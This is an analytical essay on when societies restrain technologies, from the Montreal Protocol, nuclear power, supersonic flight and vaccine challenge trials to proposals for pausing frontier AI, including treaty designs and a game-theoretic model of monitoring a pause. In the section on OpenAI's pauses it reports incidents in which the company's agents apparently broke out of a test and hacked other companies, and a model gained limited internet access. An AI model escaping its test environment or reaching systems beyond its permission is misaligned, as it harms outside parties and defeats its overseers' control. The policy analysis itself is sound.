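Manufacturers once put chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and aerosol sprays. In the 1970s scientists warned that CFCs would destroy the high-altitude ozone that screens out ultraviolet light, a cause of skin cancer. According to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*, 24 countries negotiated the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and every member of the United Nations later ratified it. The original text, in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), required members to freeze their CFC use at the 1986 level, then cut it to 80% of that level from mid-1993 and 50% from mid-1998. The treaty also let a two-thirds majority tighten the cuts for all members. Rich countries gave up CFCs by 1995 and the rest of the world by 2010.

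Every country benefits from the ozone layer whether or not it gives up CFCs, so each has a reason to leave the effort to others, and no world authority can punish those that do. The economist Scott Barrett concludes that a treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that countries find it in their own interest to join and comply. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008), he argues that a treaty must attract wide membership, make members comply and require large changes, all at once. The first two are easy to achieve if the treaty requires no changes.

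The Montreal Protocol's main tool was a ban on trade with non-members in CFCs and products containing them. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, use a simple model to show how such a ban works. Suppose there are five identical countries. Each country that gives up a harmful chemical creates a benefit of 2 for every country, including itself. A country that keeps using the chemical gets 5 from doing so. Trade with each of the other four countries is worth 3. The table shows one country's total, first with ordinary trade and then with trade banned between members and non-members.

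| Other countries that give up the chemical | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trade: give it up | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 | 22 |
| Ordinary trade: keep it | 17 | 19 | 21 | 23 | 25 |
| Linked trade: give it up | 2 | 7 | 12 | 17 | 22 |
| Linked trade: keep it | 17 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 13 |

With ordinary trade, a country always gets 3 more by keeping the chemical, so all five keep it and get 17 each, although they would get 22 each if all gave it up. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Linking trade to the treaty turns it into an assurance game, in which a country does better by staying out if only two others have joined (15 against 12) but by joining once three have (17 against 14).

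Countries in an assurance game may all wait for each other to act first. A treaty can solve this by taking effect only when enough countries have ratified it. In the five-country example, a threshold of three would be enough. Signing early is safe because the treaty has no effect until three have signed, and after that the other two will want to join. The Montreal Protocol needed ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of 1986 world consumption of the substances it controlled.

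Linking trade to the treaty works only if the trade is valuable enough. If trade with each partner were worth only 1, a country would join only after all four others had. If it were worth less than 0.75, the link would never make joining worthwhile.

Barrett and Dannenberg tested the model on German students playing in groups of five. When trade was valuable and any player could impose the link, 19 of 20 groups tried it and 15 of those coordinated very well. When trade was worth less, all 20 groups tried it and fewer than half succeeded. Groups did better under a rule that created the link only if enough players voted for it and then bound those players to cooperate. Under this rule, three-quarters of the groups created the link and coordinated successfully when trade was worth less.

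A trade ban usually hurts the country that imposes it, so the threat of one may not be believable. *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (Barrett, 1999) argues that the Montreal Protocol's threat to ban trade with non-members was believable because of leakage. If only members cut back, production would move to other countries, and members could protect their own industries by refusing to buy from those countries. The threat worked so well that members never had to carry it out. When Russia later warned that it would not comply, members hinted at trade restrictions against it too.

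Developing countries got ten extra years to make the cuts and, from 1990, payments from rich countries to cover the cost. These payments totaled $2.27 billion by mid-2007. Barrett thinks payments alone achieve little, because somebody then has to make the rich countries pay, but in this case they made it fairer to threaten poor countries with a trade ban. India, which had planned to expand its use of CFCs, joined in 1992 as its export market shrank and the money became available, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*.

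### Why the same method did not work for climate change

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited greenhouse gases, failed all three of Barrett's tests. The United States stayed out, partly because it feared leakage. China and India joined, but the treaty did not limit their emissions. Canada joined, but its emissions in 2005 were about 30% above its target. A member that emitted 100 tonnes too much was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But each country had to consent to its own next target, so it could insist on one loose enough to cancel the penalty. Barrett cites an estimate that the Montreal Protocol, by cutting CFCs, which also warm the planet, had already reduced greenhouse gas emissions by four times as much as Kyoto aimed to.

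Kyoto's members could not have just copied Montreal's trade ban. CFCs went into a short list of products, whereas making almost anything emits greenhouse gases. Two identical goods can also have very different emissions, depending on how their factories get electricity. A broad ban on trade with non-members might have started a trade war. Eichner and Pethig (2015) found in *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?* that an embargo can be unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive, depending partly on how much the countries differ. The five countries in the example above are identical, which makes linking trade to membership look more reliable than it is.

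CFCs were also an easier problem. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* points out that people could easily understand the risk of skin cancer, that reasonable substitutes existed, and that some influential countries expected to gain from giving up CFCs even if they acted alone. Those countries were never in a prisoner's dilemma, so the treaty explains less of their restraint. The American manufacturer DuPont also stood to profit from replacements because its CFC patents had expired.

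But industry support was partly a result of the treaty. Stephen Andersen, then an official at the US Environmental Protection Agency, told Inside Climate News that until governments signed the treaty, companies opposed it and disclosed hardly any alternatives. Afterwards they found more alternatives than they had expected. Wagner (2016) analysed when countries ratified the treaty, and Barrett and Dannenberg cite the results as evidence that the trade ban led countries to ratify once others had.

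The Montreal Protocol is hard to reconcile with the theory of institutional failure. The discovery in 1985 of a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica alarmed governments, but they signed the treaty before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the hole. The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade. Scientists attributed its size to unusual weather and still expect the hole to recover by the 2070s, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026).

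### Nuclear power in four countries

No treaty limits the number of nuclear power stations, so each country has made its own decision.

| | Main limit | Response to accidents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Safety rules and licensing, with no national ban | Stricter rules after Three Mile Island (1979) | About a fifth of electricity |
| Italy | National ban | Votes against nuclear power after Chernobyl (1987) and Fukushima (2011) | No working plants since 1990 |
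| Germany | A law closing existing plants | Eight reactors closed soon after Fukushima | No working plants since April 2023 |
| France | Safety rules | Went on building after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl | About two-thirds of electricity |

All four governments knew about the same accidents, so accidents alone can't explain why they chose differently. Public opposition can't either, because France had large protests too. But the French government adopted a large building programme in 1974 without putting it to a vote, and a state-owned utility carried it out, so opponents had few chances to stop it. In Italy, opponents could force a referendum. In Germany, a protest movement grew into the Green party, which entered the national government in 1998 and negotiated the first phase-out. Angela Merkel's government extended the plants' lives in 2010, then reversed that decision within months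 when the Fukushima disaster turned voters against it.

France had little coal or oil, which gave it a strong reason to build nuclear reactors. Italy also had little of either but gave up its reactors, partly because it could import electricity, much of it from French nuclear plants.

Economic conditions had begun to halt the expansion of nuclear power in the United States before the Three Mile Island accident. Demand for electricity grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, interest rates rose, and utilities cancelled orders. In 1973 the government expected nuclear power to supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000. According to AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, no American plant begun after 1978 opened until 2023, although utilities finished many older projects in between.

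### How much regulation raised the cost

AI Impacts says that safety oversight made American plants ten times as expensive to build. It cites Peter Lang's *Nuclear Power Learning and Deployment Rates* (2017), which gives a similar figure, estimating that nuclear power would cost about a tenth as much today if the early fall in costs had continued. That estimate extrapolates over several decades. American manufacturers also sold some of the first plants at fixed prices that lost them money, so early prices may understate what the plants cost to build.

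Other research attributes less of the cost increase to regulation. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) found that indirect expenses, such as supervising workers, caused more than half of the increase in American construction costs between 1976 and 1987. Safety rules explained only part of the later rise in the cost of containment buildings. But the two causes are hard to separate, because a rule that changes during construction can leave workers idle or force them to redo their work.

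Comparing countries helps a little in judging how much regulation raised the cost of building nuclear plants. In *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* (2016), Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus found that costs rose steeply in the United States, rose much less in France and fell in South Korea. Critics objected that the comparison left out interest paid during construction, which matters most for plants that take a long time to build. The evidence supports the claim that regulation raised costs substantially, but not that it raised them tenfold.

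Germany's nuclear phase-out is a clearer test of what a limit can cost, because the plants already existed. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha estimated in 2022 that it cost society between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution as power stations burned more coal.

Several governments have recently become more favorable to nuclear power. Belgium's parliament repealed its phase-out law in May 2025, and Italy's government approved a bill that year to allow reactors again. President Trump ordered the American regulator to decide on new reactors within 18 months. In January 2026 the company that owns the Fukushima plant restarted a reactor elsewhere in Japan, its first since the disaster. But Taiwan closed its last working reactor in May 2025. Expensive gas, concern about the climate and rising demand for electricity have strengthened the case for nuclear power, and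 these pressures could end a ban even if people fear accidents as much as before.

### Why building less means learning less

A technology usually gets cheaper as people make more of it, often by a roughly constant percentage each time the total number doubles. Suppose the tenth power station costs 100 units and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%. The hundredth would then cost about 48. If a government bans construction after the twentieth, the next station will still cost about 80 when the ban is lifted. High costs can then keep the technology out of use long after the ban has ended.

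AI Impacts thinks this happened to nuclear power from about 1970, as regulation and protests reduced the number of plants and small experiments. It says that countries building reactors today still use types developed before 1970. For example, China's experimental molten salt reactor is based on one that ran in Tennessee from 1965 to 1969. AI Impacts also argues that American rules slowed research worldwide, because the clusters of people and companies behind most innovation rarely move abroad intact.

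This is probably part of the explanation, but France built dozens of reactors and its costs still rose, so building more doesn't guarantee that builders learn to cut costs. France and Japan also spent heavily on a newer type, the fast breeder reactor, and got poor results. Some of the stagnation would probably have happened even under lighter rules.

### Supersonic airliners

In the 1960s the American government agreed to pay most of the cost of developing a supersonic airliner, which Boeing would build. Britain and France were already working on Concorde, and the Soviet Union had a rival design. Opponents of the American aircraft objected to the subsidy, the noise around airports, possible damage to the ozone layer, and the sonic boom, the loud bang that people on the ground hear when an aircraft passes faster than sound. In March 1971 both houses of Congress voted to end the funding, the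 Senate by 51 to 46.

Congress's 1971 vote to stop funding an American supersonic airliner is good evidence against the claim that competition forces everyone to build. Supporters had warned that the United States would lose its lead in aviation, and Britain, France and the Soviet Union continued their own programs. The warning also proved wrong. Only British Airways and Air France flew Concorde in regular service, from 1976 to 2003, and the Soviet airliner carried passengers for less than a year. But Congress had only refused a subsidy. Boeing could have continued with private money and did not, which suggests that the incentive to build was weaker than it looked.

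In 1973, the American aviation regulator banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land. This closed much of the potential market for Concorde and any successor. Because the rule limited speed instead of noise, it also applied to quiet supersonic aircraft, so companies had little reason to develop them.

The ban had lasted 52 years when President Trump ordered the regulator in June 2025 to repeal it and set a noise standard instead. That January, the start-up Boom had flown a small test aircraft faster than sound without an audible boom on the ground. In October, NASA flew its X-59, which is designed to make a soft thump instead of a boom. Better technology had weakened the original reason for the ban, and a company again wanted to sell supersonic aircraft. A limit that ends because engineers have reduced the harm is hardly a failure, although a noise standard might have led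 to quieter aircraft decades earlier.

### Infecting volunteers to test vaccines

In an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers have to wait for participants to catch the disease. Pfizer's main COVID-19 trial enrolled about 43,000 people and recorded 170 cases before the company announced its final results. In a human challenge trial, researchers give volunteers the vaccine or a placebo and then deliberately infect them. If 50 volunteers receive the placebo and half of them fall ill, that group will produce 25 cases within weeks.

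Tens of thousands of people volunteered for COVID-19 challenge trials in 2020. The first trial did not begin until March 2021, in Britain, when several vaccines were already in use. Researchers exposed young, healthy volunteers to the virus to learn how the disease develops, not to test a vaccine. About half became infected, and none became seriously ill.

Challenge trials were unusual, but AI Impacts counts at least 60 between 1970 and 2018, covering 25 pathogens. Ethics boards had reason to be cautious in 2020 because doctors had no reliable treatment for Covid-19 and did not know its long-term effects. Memories of past abuses also encouraged caution, especially the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades.

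AI Impacts thinks challenge trials might have brought vaccines forward by more than a month, and estimates that forgoing them cost trillions of dollars. Both figures are uncertain. Researchers would first have needed months to prepare the virus and find a safe dose. Results from healthy young people might not have applied to the elderly, and regulators would still have wanted safety data from thousands of other people.

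The drug companies gave up little by holding back, because they could have captured little of the benefit. Governments had much more to gain, because they were paying for lockdowns and were held responsible for the deaths. They could have funded early trials, but an official who approved one would have been blamed if a volunteer had died. Russia and China relaxed some of their usual rules and approved vaccines before Western countries did, yet Western governments did not follow. Fear of falling behind was evidently too weak to overcome the ethical objections, even in an emergency.

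### Stopping the wrong technologies

These cases contradict the claim that no society can turn down a profitable technology, but they give much less reason to think that societies choose well. Yudkowsky and Soares, on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, say that the United States essentially destroyed its nuclear industry with onerous rules, and that its drug regulator kills far more people by delaying medicines than it saves by blocking dangerous ones. They give no figures for the second claim, but they are right that a society can be able to stop technologies without knowing which ones it should stop.

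Coal kills far more people than nuclear power for the same amount of electricity, yet Germany closed its last reactors while its coal plants were still running. A nuclear accident is a single memorable event with an obvious cause, whereas nobody can say which deaths came from a particular coal plant. The same difference favours blocking challenge trials, because it is easier to identify the volunteers who might be harmed than the people who die waiting for a vaccine. The harm from CFCs was both frightening and large, and giving them up was fairly cheap.

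An optimist can reply that society could bear the mistakes. AI Impacts points out that the American economy went on growing for 45 years with far less nuclear power than people had expected, because other industries kept innovating. It reports that most of the global pauses it has studied lasted about 50 years, so they provide little evidence about whether a ban could last for centuries.

National limits worked in these cases because most of the harm was local. The United States could keep sonic booms away from its towns whatever France did with Concorde. Italy could remove the risk from its own reactors, though not the smaller risk of fallout from a French one. CFCs damage the ozone layer wherever people release them, so limiting them took a treaty, but the treaty could work despite some cheating. Emissions of one banned CFC rose after 2012, and scientists traced much of the increase to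 eastern China. Emissions fell after the Chinese authorities acted, and the ozone layer's recovery was hardly delayed.

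## Applying the tests to advanced AI

The harm people fear most from frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) would cross borders, unlike the noise of a supersonic airliner. The table classifies the main attempts to restrain frontier AI, using questions from the coding sheet for historical cases.

| Attempt | Who made it | What it limited | Legal force | Result by early December 2026 |
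|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Researchers and technology experts | Nothing | None | No halt |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Tens of thousands of signatories | Nothing | None | No ban |
| Order on Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | US Commerce Department | Foreign access to one model | Yes | Model withdrawn, newer versions released since |
| OpenAI's pauses, August and September 2026 | One company | Some of its own training | None | Training resumed |
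| Call to slow down, September 2026 | Heads of rival companies | Nothing yet | None | Outside evaluators promised |
| White House accord, September 2026 | President Trump and AI companies | Nothing yet | None | First deadline on 31 December |
| Bills in Congress | Members of both houses | Release and, in one bill, speed of progress | None yet | Not law |
| Ballot measures, November 2026 | Voters in ten states | Data centre construction | Local | Opponents of data centres won nearly all |

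### Appeals that halted nothing

In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts asked every AI laboratory to "pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, according to Nautilus. The October 2025 statement called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that the work could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Superintelligence meant AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. No laboratory paused such training, and no government imposed the ban.

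The competition theory predicts both failures, but they are weak evidence for it. The signatories couldn't show any laboratory that the others had stopped, and many developers may have thought the danger was small. The biologists who paused gene splicing in 1974 were a much smaller group and mostly shared one funder.

A July 2026 letter from 1,224 employees of the AI companies is better evidence. They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, according to the text in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make a joint slowdown possible, but didn't yet ask anyone to slow down. This request makes sense if the companies are in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma better tools for checking would not be enough.

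### Rivals who say they want to slow down

Amodei's September plan had three steps, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Each leading company would give a team of outside evaluators the same access as its employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Democratic governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

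Amodei described several levels of international agreement. The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before release, and a still harder one would set a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). The last would be a full pause.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk said within hours that they agreed with Anthropic's CEO, according to NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit evaluators, but that doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. If these men meant what they wrote, their companies would rather slow down together than race, and competition explains why none of them slowed down first. OpenAI's rules support this explanation. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down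 AI on its own*, notes that since 2025 they have allowed the company to relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them.

George Stigler's theory of regulation suggests a less flattering explanation. In *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, said that Anthropic and OpenAI were now large enough to encourage regulation, control its form and so prevent competition. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had also called for a slowdown in June, days after it reportedly filed to sell shares to the public. The details of the rules would help tell the two explanations apart. A limit on the speed of the most advanced work would restrict the leaders most, whereas an expensive licence for every developer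 would mainly hurt newcomers.

Trump replied that American law already banned dangerous technologies and that the country had to stay ahead of China. He defended the race even though leaders of the companies in it had just asked to slow it. His answer fits the competition theory at the level of states.

On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law, while Altman thought safety work need not wait for one. The suit supports the theory of institutional failure, because a law written to protect customers from cartels may discourage rivals from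 slowing down together. But the government could remove much of this obstacle by publishing guidance on what companies may agree to do.

### What OpenAI and the government did

OpenAI has twice paused some of its own work. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). The Los Angeles Times links a pause in training to an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked other companies. Rodriguez instead links a pause in OpenAI's biggest training run to discovering that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. On 20 September the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because one of them had gained limited access to the internet. It resumed on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

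A company can therefore pause its most valuable work while its rivals continue, which contradicts a strict version of the competition theory. But both pauses were short, and OpenAI used them to repair its safeguards before resuming work. The September pause, and apparently the August one, followed an incident, as the theory of institutional failure predicts. Rodriguez adds that outside testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and that the company released it anyway.

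In June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter restricting foreigners' access to its new model, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had launched the model on a Tuesday and withdrew it by the Friday, according to Schneider in *Emergency Pod*. The order is evidence against the idea that governments always act too late, but it restricted the use of a finished model and didn't stop Anthropic from building the next one.

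On 29 September Trump signed an accord with AI companies, about two weeks after he dismissed their warnings. Six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The commitments are voluntary and don't require anyone to slow down. They only partly fit the theory of institutional failure, because the government acted quickly after the warnings but chose promises it can't enforce.

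Members of Congress have proposed going further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals that would each create a regulator able to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, reversing the present default. The SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. None is law, so companies may keep building until all the veto players agree to a change. The proposals are so recent that their failure to pass so far is only weak evidence for the theory of institutional failure.

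Voters gave the clearest answer that November, when they sided against data centres in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures CNBC counted in ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). This counts against the theory of failed aggregation, since a large and divided public can evidently decide a simple yes-or-no question. But opponents mostly complained about electricity bills, water and pollution. The measures also restrict local construction much more than they restrict AI, because a company that loses a vote in one town can build in another.

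### Two designs for a binding pause

None of these decisions would stop two rival countries from building superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty intended to stop them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, published the paper in November 2025.

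The United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on its executive council. The treaty would prohibit any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, an existing Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, or about four times the limit. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored data centre.

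Much of the restraint comes from the limit on chips. If each H100 performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them perform 8 × 10¹⁵. They would need about four years to reach the upper threshold, but about two weeks to reach the lower one. Small groups could therefore break the rule on approval fairly easily, but would struggle to train anything near the prohibited size.

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a simpler restriction. Factories would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and instead make chips that can only run existing ones. The economist Barry Eichengreen, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, who helped write the proposal, argue in Mint that such a pause could last a decade or more. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it depends on mirrors from one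 German company, Zeiss.

| | Draft treaty | Chips that cannot train |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Training runs, groups of chips and some research | Production of chips able to train frontier models |
| What happens to existing chips | They move to monitored data centres | Governments register and monitor them, then phase them out |
| Who must agree | The United States and China, then nearly everyone | The United States and China, preferably with others |
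| How long it lasts | Until superintelligence is safe, possibly decades | About ten years |
| What could defeat it | Secret research and better training methods | Hidden stocks of older chips and better training methods |

Fithian told Nautilus that training Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. A country would find it hard to disguise that much computing as something else. The plan assumes that each country wants to pause if it can verify that the other is pausing, so it's designed for an assurance game. Holliday thought political willingness might be the hardest part.

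### Why waiting makes a pause harder

Both designs work only if frontier training needs many chips. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the lowest rate, a training run of 10²⁴ operations three years from now would match one of 2.7 × 10²⁵ today. The draft treaty would therefore restrict some AI research as well as training, and inspectors would have to interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers. Ideas are harder to guard than chips. Hatz reviews work by the philosopher Toby Ord, who found that Soviet spies had penetrated even the Manhattan Project and concluded that AI secrets would leak at a similar rate.

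Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and sorts them by how easily governments could recover from each. He considers four reversible, including states' refusal to accept inspections, and six difficult to reverse, including the spread of untracked chips. He considers the other five almost impossible to reverse, and three of these concern building or releasing a catastrophically dangerous model.

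A finished model is much harder to control than a training run. A company may need 100,000 chips to train a model but only a handful to run it, and the files for the best openly available models total only about a terabyte. Nobody can prove to a rival that every copy is gone. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help develop another that does direct harm. By that standard, governments may have little time, since the employees who signed the July letter wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research.

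This is a more urgent form of Collingridge's dilemma, because by the time a model proves dangerous, governments may be unable to withdraw it. Barnett proposes preparing the means of restraint before deciding whether to use them.

### How long two rivals could keep a pause

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), the economist Li Gan works out when a pause between a leading country and its rival would stop being worth keeping. The rival is six months behind. It advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's ideas, which close a fixed share of the gap each month.

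Suppose the rival advances 1 unit a month through its own research and, at first, another 3.9 by borrowing from the leader. At that combined rate of 4.9 units a month, a six-month lead is 29.4 units. If the leader halts, borrowing closes 3.9/29.4, or about 13.3%, of the remaining gap each month. The rival slows down as the gap narrows because there is less left to borrow. It catches up after ln(4.9)/0.133 months, or about 12, so a country with a six-month lead can stop for about a year before losing it.

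The 12-month catch-up time is an assumption. Gan took it and the six-month lag from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, and chose the rate of borrowing to fit them.

Each of the two governments chooses whether to pause or advance. It gets 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it advances in secret and the other doesn't respond in time, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma. With monitoring, a government caught cheating in time gets only 1.0, because the other restarts its own programme and both race. If *q* is the chance of being caught in time, the expected value of cheating is 3.2 − 2.2*q*. This falls to 2.5, the value of keeping the agreement, when *q* is about 32%.

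If monitoring would produce an average of *m* discoveries a month while someone was cheating, and countries have *w* months to respond, the chance of catching a cheater in time is 1 − e^(−*mw*). Deterrence therefore requires *m* to be at least 0.383/*w*. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*. Pausing instead of racing raises it by 1.5, so a country will accept monitoring only if *m* is at most about 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if countries have at least 6.9 months to respond.

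At the start they have 12. But the model assumes that both countries keep installing chips during the pause, doubling their compute every six months, so a rival that starts cheating later has more chips and needs less time to reach the leader's frozen position.

| Month of the pause | Months a cheating rival needs to catch up | Value of pausing after paying for monitoring | The same, if monitoring costs half as much |
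|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 | 2.07 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.49 | 2.00 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 | 1.90 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 | 1.77 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 | 1.60 |

Racing is worth 1.0, and the value of the pause falls below that at month 18.9, although the visible gap between the countries hasn't changed. If monitoring costs half as much, the pause can be sustained until month 31.8. The pause is planned to last 36 months, and after month 31.8 a cheater would have too little time left to catch up before the leader restarts. If monitoring costs twice as much, neither country would agree to the pause.

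All these inputs are scenario assumptions, and Gan doesn't present the dates as forecasts. Small changes to the inputs move the dates a long way. The limit falls from month 18.9 to month 10.9 if each country needs two months to restart after discovering cheating, or if compute doubles every three months instead of six. If the countries have equal compute, a rival six months behind needs only 4.4 months to catch up, so they couldn't agree to a pause at all unless monitoring became cheaper. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and verify it, the pause is supportable to month 25.5.

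The model also assumes milder risks than the AI scenario it draws on, in which racing at full speed carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. With risks that high, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to respond to cheating isn't believable. Monitoring can deter cheating only after both sides have done about six months of safety research, and the pause can be sustained from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

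In the model, the minimum level of monitoring is enough to deter cheating, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that to 5% at the start of the pause would require an *m* of about 0.25, which would cost each country 6.7 when it gains only 1.5 from pausing. A pause with minimum monitoring is therefore safe only if both governments calculate carefully and value the outcomes roughly as the model assumes. Gan also counts only the money and effort that monitoring takes. If inspections exposed military secrets, the Coe–Vaynman condition could rule out an agreement that looks worthwhile in the model.

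The proposal to stop making training chips targets the growth in compute, which shortens the rival's catch-up time in the model. If neither country could add to its training capacity, that time would stop falling, although better training methods could still shorten it in practice. *AI breakout time* proposes another pause, designed around the time a cheater would need, and cites the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a precedent.

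Gan's results suggest that Amodei's second step, in which democratic countries slow down first, could raise or lower the risk of a global catastrophe, depending on how they slow down. If the leader caps its monthly risk while the rival races, the chance of catastrophe rises from 80% to 97%, because the leader lingers near the most dangerous level while the rival catches up. If the leader instead devotes a steady 5% of its compute to improving capabilities and 25% to safety research, the chance falls to 41%.

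Even a joint pause may only postpone the danger. A 24-month pause reduces the chance of catastrophe to 7% if the first country to finish makes everybody safe, but the chance is still 79% if the rival's programme continues afterwards with its own hazards.

### How a pause would end

A government will hesitate to stop developing advanced AI if it can't see how it would be allowed to start again. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reviews earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and finds that none specified conditions under which the whole treaty would end. They mainly covered what happens when one member wants to leave.

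A fixed end date is easy to verify and has good precedents. But companies that expect the limits to expire can prepare to race on the day they do, and the date does not depend on whether AI has become safer. A panel of experts could judge safety better, but governments may refuse to let a panel decide for them. Finke recommends combining the two. The pause would last for a fixed time, and an organisation created at the start would specify the conditions for relaxing the limits afterwards. A member could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He chose four months because that is about the fastest anyone has yet built a frontier data centre.

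Four months' notice may be enough, because a country that gives notice is leaving openly rather than cheating in secret. In Gan's example, at month 31.8 a rival would still need slightly more than four months to catch up, so the leader would have time to restart. The notice period would become dangerous if countries could build data centres faster, or if the departing country was already nearly level with the leader.

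### The case against a pause, and the replies

Trump's main objection to restraint is rivalry with China. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, quotes the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead. If the winner really takes everything, the gain from cheating would be so great that hardly any agreement could deter it.

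In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reply that the United States could lose the race, that fear of a sudden shift in power could start a war, and that humans could lose control of the winning AI. They also think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American rush to build it could push China into competing. Fithian told Nautilus that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI, which would give the United States some room to hold back first.

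But the American lead makes a pause safer for Washington and less attractive to Beijing. Amodei wants to slow down and to tighten controls on the chips China can buy. The New Indian Express describes a model in which a country that is behind uses the leader's pause to catch up. That country stops racing when it starts to fear a catastrophe, not when its chip supply falls. On that view, sharing evidence of accidents with China would do more to slow it down than another export control would. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would give up the American lead, and any plan that kept the lead would have to offer China something else.

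The nuclear comparison supports that worry. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. According to one study in Hatz's review, the Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The same study argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. The United States and China have no comparable understanding about AI.

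Critics also object that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Amodei compared his speed limit to Cold War agreements that capped missiles. The New Indian Express answers that nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement from outside, whereas satellites could count missiles. In 1963 governments banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but left out underground tests because they couldn't detect them from a distance. This objection is strong against a speed limit but weaker against limits on chips, which inspectors can count, and the nuclear comparison is most useful there. Hatz adds that the early nuclear years are instructive even if AI isn't much like nuclear weapons, since a frightening new technology briefly made governments take radical proposals seriously.

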